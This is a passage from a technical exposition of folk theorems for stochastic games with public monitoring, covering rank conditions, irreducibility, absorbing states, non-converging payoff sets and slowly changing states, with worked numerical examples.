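This rule satisfies the promise-keeping and incentive constraints in every period. The payoff vector may leave W during the block but must be back in W at the end.

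In direction (1, 0) of the two-player example, suppose v gives player 1 a payoff of 1.8. The program's solution gives him 2.8, so ε = 1. Let δ = 0.99, and suppose the game starts in state 1, moves immediately to state 2 and stays there. His increment is 2 in the first period and zero afterwards. His continuation payoff is 1.810 after one period, 1.800 after two and 1.790 after three. The move to the better state raises this payoff once, while the adjustment for ε lowers it every period. On every other path, his continuation payoff after three periods is also below 1.8.

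The general argument is the same. Any path through the states consists of complete cycles and a remainder that visits no state twice. The increments on the cycles sum to at most zero. With N states, the remainder has at most N − 1 steps. If no step raises the weighted payoff by more than K, the total change over the block is at most about

(1 − δ) [(N − 1)K − nε].

This is negative if n > (N − 1)K/ε. Discounting helps the players slightly if they receive positive increments early in the block and offsetting negative ones later. But for a fixed n this effect is of order (1 − δ)², so it becomes negligible as δ approaches 1.

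At the end of the block, all continuation vectors lie below the tangent line at v by an amount proportional to 1 − δ, and their distance from v is at most a constant times 1 − δ. The curvature argument for repeated games then shows that they are inside W. Because W is compact, the same n and the same lower bound on δ work for all its points. The players start a new block from whichever state they have reached, so the vectors in W are PPE payoffs from every state.

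Fudenberg and Yamamoto use blocks of random length that end when the state first returns to its initial value, so the continuation payoffs belong to the same set as the original payoffs. For each starting state, E_ω(δ) is the largest set that reproduces itself in this way, at every discount factor and even in games that are not irreducible. Blocks of fixed length lack this property because they may end in a different state, but they lead to a program for computing the limit set even when the folk theorem fails.

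### When the starting state stops mattering

The theorem's assumption about the starting state concerns the equilibrium payoffs, which the analyst is trying to find. Irreducibility, a condition on the transition probabilities, ensures that this assumption holds. Hörner and colleagues call a game irreducible if every state is reachable from every other, whatever Markov strategies the players use.

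To see why this is enough, suppose v is a PPE payoff vector for the game that starts in state 2, but the players start in state 1. Consider a game that ends when they reach state 2, with v as the final payoff. This game has an equilibrium in Markov strategies. The players can use these strategies until they reach state 2 and then switch to the PPE that gives v. The combined strategies form a PPE of the game that starts in state 1. Irreducibility bounds the expected wait, so the payoffs during the wait count for less and less as δ approaches 1, and the total payoff approaches v.

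We can check whether a particular state is unavoidable without listing all the strategies:

1. Start with a set that contains only that state.
2. Add every state from which all action profiles have a positive probability of entering the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing to add.

If the set grows to include all the states, the players can't avoid the original state forever; otherwise, they can remain among the states left over. A game is irreducible if every state passes this test, but Hörner and colleagues note that their theorem needs only one state to pass. In the two-player example, either action leads to the other state with probability at least 0.1, so both states pass.

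Demand that rises and falls regardless of what firms do is a simple irreducible case. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also mention a model by Besanko and colleagues in which a firm gains know-how by making sales and loses it through "organizational forgetting". A state that nobody can leave, such as permanent bankruptcy, violates irreducibility if there are other states. Renault and Ziliotto's *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games* shows that the equilibrium payoff set does not converge in some stochastic games.

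The choice of state variable can affect the result of the test. Since everyone sees the signals, an analyst could add the latest signal to the state without changing the game. But if the signal reveals everyone's actions, the players can avoid some of the resulting states by never choosing the actions that lead to them. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore recommend keeping the set of states as small as possible.

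Two-player games with alternating moves satisfy the theorem's assumption without being irreducible. The state is the most recent action, which also shows whose turn it is. If player 1 always chooses the same action, the states for his other actions never occur. But the starting state directly affects payoffs only in the first period, because the action player 1 then chooses becomes the new state. Hörner and colleagues therefore include these games among those their theorem covers. Monitoring is perfect in these games, since everyone sees the state.

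### With one player: the average-cost equation

With one player, the program gives a standard result of dynamic programming. The only directions are +1 and −1. In direction +1, the upper bound above shows that the score is at most v*, the highest long-run average payoff that any Markov strategy can achieve.

In direction −1, the signs in the cycle constraints are reversed, so the increments are at least h(ω′) − h(ω) for some numbers h. The player must also be unable to gain by changing her action in any state. Her payoff v is therefore at least what she gets from the actions of the best Markov strategy. Averaging over the states that this strategy visits shows that v is at least v*. M must then be the single point v*, and the numbers h satisfy

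v* + h(ω) = max over a of [u(ω, a) + Σ p(ω′|ω, a) h(ω′)].

This is the average-cost optimality equation, which operations researchers use to solve routing, inventory and queueing problems. The number h(ω) is called the relative value of state ω. Here M has no interior, but the player's discounted payoff still converges to v*, because its limit must lie in M.

For the machine, v* = 2, h(good) = 2 and h(worn) = 0 solve the equation. When the machine is worn, repairing it gives 0 + 2 = 2, while running it gives 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. When it is good, both sides equal 4: 2 + 2 = 3 + 0.5 × 2. An owner who never repaired the machine would average 11/7, or about 1.57.

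In their *Supplement to "Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games"*, Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015) give a short direct proof for irreducible problems. It starts with the usual equation for the discounted value v_δ(ω):

v_δ(ω) = max over a of [(1 − δ) u(ω, a) + δ Σ p(ω′|ω, a) v_δ(ω′)].

Subtracting δv* from both sides, dividing by 1 − δ and letting δ approach 1 gives the average-cost equation, where h(ω) is the limit of [v_δ(ω) − v*]/(1 − δ). For the machine, [v_δ(good) − v_δ(worn)]/(1 − δ) is 2.07 at δ = 0.9 and approaches 2 as δ approaches 1. Hörner and colleagues also show that v* is unique and that h is unique up to an added constant.

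In games with several players, the increments combine relative values with rewards and punishments. The increments of 2 and −2 in direction (1, 0) of the two-player example were purely relative values, and the gap of 1.25 in direction (1, 1) was purely an incentive.

### When actions don't affect the state

Suppose the next state depends only on the current one, with probability q(ω′|ω), and is independent of the signal. Hörner and colleagues prove that if the transitions are irreducible, M depends on q only through the long-run frequency μ(ω) of each state. They stress that this holds even when the folk theorem fails, and that it seems hard to prove without the program.

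We can see why by looking at the increments. Since players can't influence the next state, only the average increment after each signal matters:

x̄(ω, y) = Σ q(ω′|ω) x(ω→ω′, y).

Averaging the inequality for h over the next state gives λ·x̄(ω, y) ≤ g(ω), where g(ω) is the expected change in h. The long-run average of g is zero, because h can't keep rising or falling forever. Conversely, if the transitions are irreducible, any g whose long-run average is zero comes from some h. The only restriction on g in the program is therefore Σ μ(ω) g(ω) = 0, so the transition probabilities matter only through μ.

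This also makes the score easy to compute. Let k_ω(λ) be the score of the repeated game in which the state is always ω. Replacing the limit of zero on weighted payments with g(ω) raises this score by exactly g(ω). The program can therefore shift weighted payoff between states until they all have the same value, which is

k(λ) = Σ μ(ω) k_ω(λ).

The analyst can solve the ordinary program separately for each state and average the scores.

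For example, suppose demand for the partners' project is high half the time and low half the time. When demand is low, they play the original partnership game with its single joint signal. When it is high, all the expected payoffs double, but the signal probabilities don't change. Every score is twice as large in the high state as in the low state, so the average score is 1.5 times the original. M therefore grows by half in each dimension, and the highest equal payoff rises from 5/3 to 5/2.

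This limit is the same whether demand changes between high and low with probability 0.5 or 0.01 each period. But in the second case, each spell of high or low demand lasts 100 periods on average, so the partners have to be much more patient before the limit is a good approximation.

The averaging formula also applies when the quality of the signal depends on demand. Suppose the payoffs never change, but the signal carries no information when demand is low. Both partners then shirk in those periods, and the score in direction (1, 1) is zero. Their average total payoff is at most half of 10/3, or 5/3. The signal in high-demand periods can't motivate the partners to work when demand is low, however informative it is.

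## Testing for a folk theorem when actions move the state

When actions affect the state, an analyst can no longer score each state separately, and solving the full program in every direction takes a lot of work. As in repeated games, a rank test can often make this unnecessary. If the game passes, very patient players can sustain essentially every payoff vector that is feasible and individually rational in the long run, so the analyst only has to compute that set.

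### What players can get in the long run

In a stochastic game, actions determine both what players earn in each state and how often the game is in that state, so feasible payoffs are long-run averages. Let F(ω) be the set of average payoff vectors that very patient players could reach from state ω if they ignored their incentives. Every corner of F(ω) comes from a profile of pure Markov strategies. To find the set, an analyst can list these profiles, work out the long-run share of periods the game spends in each state under each one, and average the payoffs with those shares as weights.

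In the two-player game from the previous section, player 1 gets 3 in state 2 when player 2 chooses R, but (3, 0) is not feasible because the game cannot stay in state 2 forever. His highest long-run average is 2.8, which we found earlier using L in state 1 and R in state 2. At δ = 0.9, these strategies give him 2.62 if the game starts in state 1 and 2.82 if it starts in state 2. At δ = 0.99, they give him 2.78 and 2.80.

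Player i's long-run minmax payoff, m_i(ω), is the lowest average payoff the others can hold her to, starting from state ω, when she responds as well as she can over the whole game. We cannot compute it one state at a time, because the punishers may let her earn more today to reach a state where she earns less for a long time, and she may accept less today to avoid that state.

F(ω) is the same for every starting state if the players can together move the game from any state to any other. Yamamoto (2019), in *Stochastic games with hidden states*, calls such states communicating. Patient players lose almost nothing by first moving to the state they prefer. The result also holds if the game has temporary states, such as a start-up phase, that it must eventually leave for good.

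Minmax payoffs require a stronger condition, because the punished player won't help the others reach the state in which they can hurt her most. Fudenberg and Yamamoto assume that no single player can prevent the others from reaching any given state. They call such games irreducible, although their condition is weaker than the definition used so far, which covers every combination of Markov strategies. Under their condition, the others can move the game from ω to ω′ whatever player i does, and then minmax her there. The expected wait is bounded, so it hardly matters to patient players. Therefore m_i(ω) is at most m_i(ω′), and exchanging the two states shows that the two payoffs are equal.

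The following game has communicating states but fails this condition. Two players each get 2 per period in a good state and 0 in a bad one. The game moves from good to bad only if both choose to exploit a resource, and from bad to good only if both choose to rebuild it. Together they can reach any average payoff from 0 to 2 from either state. But either player alone can keep the game in its current state, so the minmax payoff is 2 in the good state and 0 in the bad one.

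Let F* be the set of payoff vectors that are feasible from every state and give each player i at least m_i(ω) in every state ω. If the starting state doesn't matter, F* is the long-run feasible and individually rational set.

### Dutta's theorem for observed actions

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved the first of the three folk theorems discussed here, for games in which everyone sees the state and all past actions. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, lists its assumptions:

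1. The long-run feasible set is the same for every starting state.
2. Each player's long-run minmax payoff is the same for every starting state.
3. The feasible set has as many dimensions as there are players.

Players also observe a public random draw. Patient players can then sustain every payoff vector in the interior of F* in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This equilibrium is also a PPE because actions are public.

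The construction adapts Fudenberg and Maskin's for repeated games. If player i deviates, the others minmax her for T periods. They then move to a plan that gives her less than the original plan but rewards them for having carried out the punishment. As in repeated games, full dimension makes it possible to reward them without also rewarding her.

The punishment now has to last long enough for the state to change. If player i deviates in a state where she earns a lot, and that state usually lasts ten periods, five periods of punishment may barely hurt her. With finitely many states, her average payoff over a long enough punishment is close to her long-run minmax payoff, whichever state the punishment starts in.

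The order also matters, because the analyst must fix the punishment length T before raising δ. With T = 100, payoffs after the punishment have a weight of 0.37 at δ = 0.99 and 0.90 at δ = 0.999. If the analyst instead fixed δ and lengthened the punishment, this weight would approach zero, and no later reward could motivate the punishers.

In two-player repeated games with observed actions, mutual minmaxing makes the full-dimension condition unnecessary. Yamamoto warns that this approach can fail in stochastic games, because payoffs while both players minmax each other may depend on the current state, even if each player's minmax payoff doesn't. A player may then gain a lot by deviating from the punishment to change the state. Yamamoto therefore uses a separate punishment for each player, even in two-player games.

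Dutta's theorem also needs an infinite horizon. Marlats gives a two-player game that satisfies all three assumptions, where (4, 2.5) is feasible and individually rational. If the game never ends, patient players can get as close to these payoffs as they like. But if it has a known last period, then in every equilibrium the players play the same one-shot equilibrium, worth (3, 2), whenever they are in the main state before the last period. Average payoffs therefore stay close to (3, 2), however long the game lasts.

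### Treating a return to the same state as the next period

Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that, with noisy public signals, keeping a separate record for each state and letting play there depend only on earlier visits works if actions don't affect transitions. Otherwise it can fail even for one player. Suppose that in state 1 she can choose an action that gives her 1 and leads to state 2, where she gets nothing, or an action that gives her nothing and leads to state 3, where she gets 3. States 2 and 3 both lead back to state 1. If she considered only her payoff in state 1, she would choose the first action, but the second is better whenever δ is above 1/3.

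Their own method, return generation, follows everything that happens between two visits to the same state. For a state ω and a set W of payoff vectors, it works as follows:

1. Start the game in ω and choose a target payoff vector v in W.
2. Choose public strategies for the players to follow until the state is next ω.
3. For each public history h that could lead up to this return, choose a vector w(h) in W as the continuation payoffs from then on.
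4. Check that the expected discounted payoffs before the return, plus the discounted continuation payoffs, equal v.
5. Check that no player can gain by deviating at any point before the return.

If this is possible for every v in W, then W is return-generating. If W is also bounded, all its vectors are PPE payoffs of the game that starts in ω. The proof is the same as for self-generating sets, except that the players choose new strategies at each return instead of in every period. With only one state, the game returns to it in every period, so the two methods are the same.

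Suppose the players use a Markov strategy profile α until the return, which comes after a random number of periods T. Let D be the expected value of δᵀ, and let v_α be the payoff vector from using α forever, starting in ω. Since α starts afresh at each return, v_α equals the payoffs before the return plus D times v_α. The payoffs before the return are therefore (1 − D)v_α, and the target satisfies

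v = (1 − D) v_α + D w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w(h), with less weight on later returns. This is the promise-keeping equation of a repeated game with stage payoffs v_α and discount factor D. In the two-player example, if both players choose R, the game takes two periods on average to return to state 1. At δ = 0.99, D is about 0.981, so a loop counts for about twice as much as a single period.

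The increments calculated earlier for this example show how later payoffs can motivate both players to choose R. For patient players, we can add up the increments over a loop that starts and ends in state 1. If the game stays in state 1, player 1's continuation payoff rises by about 1.625(1 − δ), at player 2's expense. If the game spends n periods in state 2 before returning, his continuation payoff falls by about 1.625(n − 1)(1 − δ), and hers rises by the same amount. Long stays in state 2 benefit him and hurt her, so she is compensated when the game returns to state 1.

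### Rewards that depend on the path back

To prove their folk theorem, Fudenberg and Yamamoto use Markov strategies between returns to ω and let the continuation payoffs provide all the incentives. From each state, they choose a path to ω that has positive probability whatever any single player does. A player earns a bonus for her action in that state only if the game follows this path, and the size of the bonus depends on the signals along it.

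For the partners with separate reports, a bonus that is certain to be paid must differ by 10/3 between a good and a bad report. Suppose instead that the bonus is paid only if the game returns to ω in the next period, which happens with probability 1/4 whatever the partner's action and report. Ignoring discounting, the difference must then be 40/3.

On a longer path, the players must carry the bonus forward without creating new incentives. If the next step has probability 1/4 regardless of anyone's action, the players can multiply the bonus by four. If actions affect this probability, the multiplier must vary with the signal so that each action leads to the same expected bonus.

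These adjustments are possible if the signals pass rank tests for individual transitions. For a transition from ω to ω′, each player's matrix has a row for each action, a column for each signal y, and the joint probabilities p(y, ω′|ω, a) as entries. Only the transitions along certain paths need to pass. Between any two states there must be a path on which every pure action profile has individual full rank at every step. There must also be a path on which, at every step, each pair of players has some profile with pairwise full rank.

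The last part of the proof differs from the one for repeated games because rewards that work at one discount factor may not yield suitable rewards at a higher one. Suppose a game with one player alternates between a state where she gets 1 and a state where she gets 0. At δ = 0.5, her payoff starting from the first state is 2/3, and it is 2/3 again each time the game returns there. To give her 2/3 at δ = 0.9, her continuation payoff at the first return would have to be 0.70, which is not an average of the old continuation payoff and the target, both of which are 2/3. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore construct rewards for every high δ and show that the same bounds apply to all of them. The continuation payoffs then stay inside W by the curvature argument.

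### Using the next state as evidence

Hörner and colleagues independently proved a folk theorem with weaker rank conditions. In their matrix for a player in state ω, each row again represents one of her actions, but there is a column for every pair of signal and next state. The entries in a row are the probabilities p(y, ω′|ω, a) for all these pairs. Their conditions are:

1. In every state, every pure action profile has individual full rank for every player.
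2. In every state, for every pair of players, some action profile, possibly randomised, has pairwise full rank.

The required ranks are the same as in a repeated game, counting only the actions available in the current state. Under these conditions, the limit set M equals F*. If the feasible set and the minmax payoffs don't depend on the starting state, and F* has a nonempty interior, the set of PPE payoffs converges to F* for every starting state.

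The proof constructs increments for the program with cycle constraints. For a direction λ with at least two nonzero weights, it starts from a Markov strategy profile with the highest long-run weighted payoff. If the action profile in some state lacks pairwise full rank, a small change gives one that has it, because almost all nearby profiles do. The increments have two parts. The first gives each player the same payoff in every state, without regard to incentives. The second consists of transfers that make every player indifferent between all actions, which exist because of pairwise full rank. These transfers have an expected value of zero for each player, and their weighted sum is zero after every signal and next state, so they don't affect the cycle constraints.

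When both players choose R in the two-player example, player 1 earns nothing in state 1. The first part of his increment is 1.5 whether the game stays in state 1 or moves. The second part adds 0.125 if the game stays and subtracts 1.125 if it moves, which averages to zero because the game stays with probability 0.9. The two parts sum to the increments found earlier, 1.625 if the game stays and 0.375 if it moves.

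The score is therefore as high as feasibility allows. In the direction that minimises player i's payoff, the others use strategies close to her minmax punishment, and she plays a long-run best response. Individual full rank for the others is enough to motivate them, and she gets approximately her minmax payoff.

### Why signals alone are a stricter test

Fudenberg and Yamamoto's matrix for a transition consists of some of the columns of Hörner and colleagues' matrix for the current state. Adding columns never lowers the rank, so a game that passes the test for signals alone also passes the joint test. The reverse is not true. The two firms with ten output levels each need at least 19 signals to pass Fudenberg and Yamamoto's test, but with four states, five signals can be enough for the joint test because they give its matrix 20 columns.

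The partnership with a single good or bad signal shows what the next state can add. Suppose demand is high in the next period with probability 0.7 if partner 1 works and 0.4 if he shirks, whatever partner 2 does. Given the partners' actions, demand is independent of the signal. When both are supposed to work, the rows are as follows:

| | Good, high | Good, low | Bad, high | Bad, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
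| **Both work** | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| **Partner 2 shirks** | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Players can't tell from the signal alone which partner shirked, but low demand is evidence against partner 1 only. The matrix has the required rank of 3, and the other profiles also satisfy the individual rank condition, so the game passes the joint test. It fails the test for signals alone because two signals give a rank of at most 2.

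Suppose also that high demand doubles all expected payoffs. If both partners always work, demand is high 70% of the time and each gets an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. Patient partners can get as close to this as they like. If demand were high 70% of the time whatever they did, the partners could learn nothing about each other's actions from it, and the highest equal payoff would be 1.7 × 5/3, or about 2.83.

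When actions are observed, it also matters whether the analyst records them in the signal or only in the state. If the signal includes everyone's actions, irreducible games pass both tests. If only the state includes them, the test for signals alone fails because a given transition already determines the actions, and irreducibility fails too.

### A game with no signals at all

In the two-player example, players see only whether the state changes. Here is the matrix for state 1, when player 1 is supposed to choose R:

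| | Game stays | Game moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses L** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Player 1 chooses R** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Player 2 has no choice** | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Player 1 has two actions and player 2 has one, so pairwise full rank requires a rank of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The matrix has rank 2 whenever the probabilities of staying after L and R differ, as they do here. State 2 is the same with the players exchanged, so the example passes the joint test. It fails Fudenberg and Yamamoto's test because without signals each transition gives only one column.

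To compute F*, we first find the long-run payoffs from the four pairs of pure Markov strategies:

| Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Share of time in state 1 | Long-run payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| R | R | 1/2 | 3/2, 3/2 |
| L | R | 1/10 | 2.8, 0.1 |
| R | L | 9/10 | 0.1, 2.8 |

The feasible set is the quadrilateral with these four corners. Each player's minmax payoff is 1 from either state. A player who always chooses L gets 1 in his own state and at least 1 in the other, and he can't get more than 1 if the other player also always chooses L.

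The requirement that player 2 get at least 1 cuts off the corner (2.8, 0.1). The edge from (3/2, 3/2) to this corner lowers player 2's payoff by 1.4 and raises player 1's by 1.3. Player 2's payoff reaches 1 after falling by 0.5, which is 5/14 of the way along the edge. There player 1 gets

3/2 + (5/14) × 1.3 = 55/28 ≈ 1.96.

By symmetry, the limit set has corners (1, 1), (55/28, 1), (3/2, 3/2) and (1, 55/28). At (55/28, 1), player 2 is always generous but gets only her minmax payoff, while player 1 is generous only part of the time.

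The value 55/28 is specific to staying probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If they are 1/3 after L and 2/3 after R, the corner (2.8, 0.1) becomes (7/3, 1/3), and the same calculation gives 13/7, or about 1.86.

The folk theorem holds even if the game is certain to stay after R, as long as it can move after L. Each player can then keep the game in his own state forever, so the game is not irreducible. But the players can still reach either state by acting together, and the minmax payoff is 1 in both, so the assumptions about the starting state hold. The limit set becomes the triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2).

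If staying is equally likely after L and R, the test fails and, as noted earlier, (1, 1) is the only PPE payoff vector. But F* remains large. For example, it includes (7/4, 1) when both probabilities are 1/2.

A tiny difference between the probabilities restores the folk theorem, but the players may have to be extremely patient. If staying has probability 0.50 after L and 0.51 after R, the increments for staying and moving must differ by 100. At δ = 0.99, continuation payoffs must therefore differ by about 1.01. Each player's equilibrium payoffs lie between 1 and about 1.8, so they cannot differ by that much, and (1, 1) is still the only PPE payoff vector at that discount factor.

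### When some players are short-run

Passing the rank test does not guarantee a folk theorem if some players live for only one period. Hörner and colleagues give the example of two political parties that alternate in power. The party in power either honours a fixed tax rate or confiscates everything that households produce. Households see only which party is in power, and produce only if they think it is likely enough to honour the tax. A party that honours the tax is more likely to stay in power.

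Suppose production is worth 1 and costs households 0.2, and the tax is 0.3. A party stays in power with probability 0.9 after honouring the tax and 0.1 after confiscating. Households produce if the party in power honours the tax with probability at least 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. If both parties honour it with exactly this probability, each party's average payoff is 0.4.

In equilibrium, a party must be willing to honour the tax even though confiscating would gain it 0.7 today. Losing power must therefore reduce its future payoff by at least 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Even a party that honours the tax loses power a tenth of the time, so it can average at most 0.3 − 0.0875, or about 0.21. The probabilities pass the rank test, but the limit set is only the square in which each party gets between 0 and 0.21. The parties can't avoid this loss by compensating each other, because the bound on each party's payoff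 holds even when the other's payoff has no weight.

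## When the starting state keeps mattering or cannot be seen

The limit theorems for stochastic games assume that everyone sees the current state and that the starting state hardly affects what very patient players can get. Either assumption can fail, for example when a firm goes bankrupt for good, demand changes only once in twenty years, or nobody knows how much oil is left in a field. Equilibrium payoffs may then depend on the starting state however patient the players are, or may fail to converge as the players become more patient.

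### States that players cannot leave

A state is absorbing if the game never leaves it. If a game has two absorbing states, players cannot get from one to the other, so no state passes the earlier test for being unavoidable. *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game* (Sorin, 1986) gives a small example with observed actions. The players receive the payoffs in the cell they chose forever if player 1 plays top, but only once before playing again if he plays bottom.

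| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses top** | 1, 0 forever | 0, 2 forever |
| **Player 1 chooses bottom** | 0, 1 and play again | 1, 0 and play again |

The program with cycle constraints can't solve this game. Staying in an absorbing state is a one-step cycle, so no score can exceed the weighted payoff in that state. One absorbing state therefore rules out every payoff except (1, 0), and the other rules out every payoff except (0, 2), so M is empty.

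At every discount factor, the only Nash equilibrium payoff vector is (1/2, 2/3), which gives both players just their minmax payoffs. To see why player 2 can't get more, let w be her highest equilibrium payoff, and let s be the probability that player 1 chooses top in the first period of an equilibrium that gives her w. Sorin shows that both players must randomise in that period, so left and right are equally good for her. Her continuation payoff is at most w, which gives two bounds:

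w ≤ (1 − s)(1 − δ + δw) from left, and w ≤ 2s + (1 − s)δw from right.

If we solve both bounds for w, the first decreases in s and the second increases. The highest possible w is therefore 2/3, which occurs where the bounds meet, at s = (1 − δ)/(3 − δ). A similar argument limits player 1's payoff to 1/2.

The answer changes if we ask for strategies that work in every sufficiently long game. A payoff vector is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, there is a single strategy profile that, in all such games, gives payoffs within ε of the vector and lets no player gain more than ε by deviating. In Sorin's game, these vectors form the segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), which does not include (1/2, 2/3).

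To reach a point on the segment, player 2 chooses left with a fixed probability a between 1/2 and 2/3. Player 1 chooses top with a small probability, which he raises when the frequency of her past left choices is above a and lowers when it is below a. He almost certainly chooses top eventually, and the expected payoffs are then close to (a, 2(1 − a)). He accepts a because bottom earns him only 1 − a per period. If player 2 chose left more often, he would probably choose top while she was choosing left, which would leave her with nothing. If she chose left less often, the game might never end, but she would average at most about a, which is no more than 2(1 − a).

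The same strategies are also approximate equilibria of the discounted game when δ is high enough, so the gap is between exact and approximate equilibrium. An analyst who computes exact equilibria and lets δ approach 1 will find only the minmax payoffs, although very patient players could do better if they ignored tiny gains from deviating.

These strategies are not simple, however. Player 1's payoffs are those of the Big Match, a well-known zero-sum game in which he can guarantee almost 1/2 in every long game. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) proves that he can guarantee almost nothing if he has only finitely many memory states and his opponent can see which one he is in. He can succeed if the number of memory states grows with the logarithm of the number of periods.

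### Payoff sets without a limit

The discounted payoffs converge in Sorin's game, but Renault and Ziliotto give examples in which they don't, even though players see all states and actions.

In the first example, player 1 can end the game with payoffs of (1/2, 0) forever or pass the move to player 2. She can end it with (0, 1/2) forever or take them both to a third state:

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
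|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses top** | 1, 0 and play again | −1, −1 forever |
| **Player 1 chooses bottom** | −1, −1 forever | 0, 1 forever |

Each player will go on to the third state only if it is worth at least 1/2 to that player. Their payoffs there never sum to more than 1, so each must get exactly 1/2. They can do this only by playing top and left for N periods and then bottom and right, where δᴺ = 1/2.

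For most discount factors, no whole number N satisfies this equation. At δ = 0.99, for example, the only equilibrium payoff vector is (1/2, 0). At δ ≈ 0.990005, N = 69 satisfies it. Player 1 is then indifferent between his first two choices, and he can give player 2 any payoff from 0 to 1/2 by randomising between them. Discount factors of both kinds lie arbitrarily close to 1, so the payoff set keeps switching between a point and a segment as δ approaches 1.

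This example depends on exact payoffs, but Renault and Ziliotto's second example does not. Player 1 can take 1 immediately or wait for a payoff of 3. If he earns nothing while waiting, he is indifferent only when 3δᴺ = 1 for some whole number N. At those discount factors, player 2 can get any payoff from 1/2 to 1. At all others, at most one equilibrium payoff vector gives her between 1/2 and 3/4. Changing the payoffs slightly shifts the discount factors at which player 1 is indifferent but doesn't eliminate them.

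Neither example works if the players can use a public random draw. In the first, they can toss a fair coin in the third state and get 1/2 each at any δ. The payoff sets in these examples also have no interior, and Renault and Ziliotto leave open whether sets with an interior must converge.

They also prove that the set of payoffs from equilibria in Markov strategies always converges as δ approaches 1, because finitely many polynomial inequalities describe these equilibria and a set described this way can't keep oscillating. An analyst can therefore always find some equilibrium payoffs that have a limit, though this set may leave out others.

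### What remains open for three or more players

Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Nobody knows whether this is true for three or more players. Neyman still lists the problem as open in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), and *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) calls a closely related question one of the main open problems in game theory. Proofs exist for some cases, including three-player games with only one nonabsorbing state and games in which players move one at a time. The 2025 paper adds a class of games with one nonabsorbing state and restricted transitions.

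A stopping game ends as soon as any player decides to stop. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that every three-player stopping game with integrable payoffs has an approximate equilibrium. For four or more players, the proof requires the information that arrives over time to include enough fresh randomness. Without this condition, it was still unknown in November 2026 whether an approximate equilibrium always exists, except in games with a last period, where backward induction shows that one does.

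Discounted equilibria still exist at every δ for any number of players. The open question matters to those who want strategies that don't depend on the exact discount factor. Neyman shows that if a game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, then for any tolerance there is a finite list of strategy profiles such that, however the players weight later periods less than earlier ones, some profile on the list is an approximate equilibrium. That profile remains one when the weights change slightly. If a mediator sends private messages in every period, finite games with any number of players have robust approximate equilibria.

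### When the state changes slowly

Payoffs can also depend on the starting state when no state is absorbing, because a state may last longer than the period the players care about. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study this case by making the periods shorter. The players' discount rate and the rate at which the state changes both stay fixed per unit of time, while the signal in each period remains equally informative. As δ approaches 1, the probability of moving from state ω to ω′ in one period is

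(1 − δ) γ(ω′|ω, a).

If players discount at 5% a year, γ is the average number of such moves in 20 years (one divided by the discount rate), assuming the game keeps returning to ω and the players keep choosing a.

Let γ(ω, a) be the sum of these rates over all other states. Suppose the players choose a until the state changes and then receive the continuation vector w(ω′). In the limit, their payoff is

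ψ(ω, a, w) = [u(ω, a) + Σ γ(ω′|ω, a) w(ω′)] / [1 + γ(ω, a)].

Pęski and Wiseman call this the pseudo-instantaneous payoff. The current state has weight 1/(1 + γ(ω, a)), which doesn't vanish as periods shorten, so the starting state still matters. In the patient limit, by contrast, the chance of leaving a state in each period stays fixed while each period's weight in the payoff shrinks.

For example, suppose demand alternates between low and high for the partners with separate reports, and high demand doubles their payoffs. If γ = 1 in both states and both partners always work, each gets

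v(low) = [2 + v(high)]/2 and v(high) = [4 + v(low)]/2,

so v(low) = 8/3 and v(high) = 10/3. The patient limit gives 3 from either state. For other values of γ, the difference between the two payoffs is 2/(1 + 2γ). With a discount rate of 5% a year, demand that changes every two years on average has γ = 10 and a difference of about 0.1, so the patient limit is a fairly good approximation. If demand changes every twenty years, γ = 1 and the difference is 2/3.

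### Feasible and individually rational payoffs in slow games

The payoffs that are feasible in one state now depend on what players can sustain in the others. Pęski and Wiseman therefore define feasibility and individual rationality for a family F of sets of payoff vectors, with one set F(ω) for each state ω.

- F is self-feasible if every vector in F(ω) is a weighted average of vectors ψ(ω, a, w), where each w(ω′) belongs to F(ω′).
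- F is self-individually rational if every vector in F(ω) gives each player i at least the minimum, over the others' randomised actions and over continuation vectors in F, of the maximum of ψ_i over her own actions.

Let V be the largest family with both properties. An analyst can find V by starting with sets that are too large and repeatedly removing the vectors that violate either property.

The limits of PPE payoffs always lie in V. For the converse, Pęski and Wiseman assume Hörner and colleagues' two rank conditions, but apply them to the signals alone. With these conditions, if there are finitely many states and every V(ω) has a nonempty interior, the PPE payoff set from each starting state ω converges to V(ω) for almost all payoffs and transition rates.

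Individual rationality has to refer to F because players can threaten only continuation payoffs that they would accept. In one example, the game moves permanently from state 1 to state 2 at rate 1. Player 2 could hold player 1 to 0 in state 2, but only by choosing an action that gives her −2. Any feasible vector that gives her at least 0 there gives him at least 4. In state 1, one of his actions gives him 1 whatever she does, so he gets at least (1 + 4)/2 = 5/2 in any PPE. The usual minmax calculation gives a lower bound of only 1/2 because it lets her punish him in state 2 forever. Under that bound, payoffs such as 9/4 for player 1 would wrongly appear sustainable.

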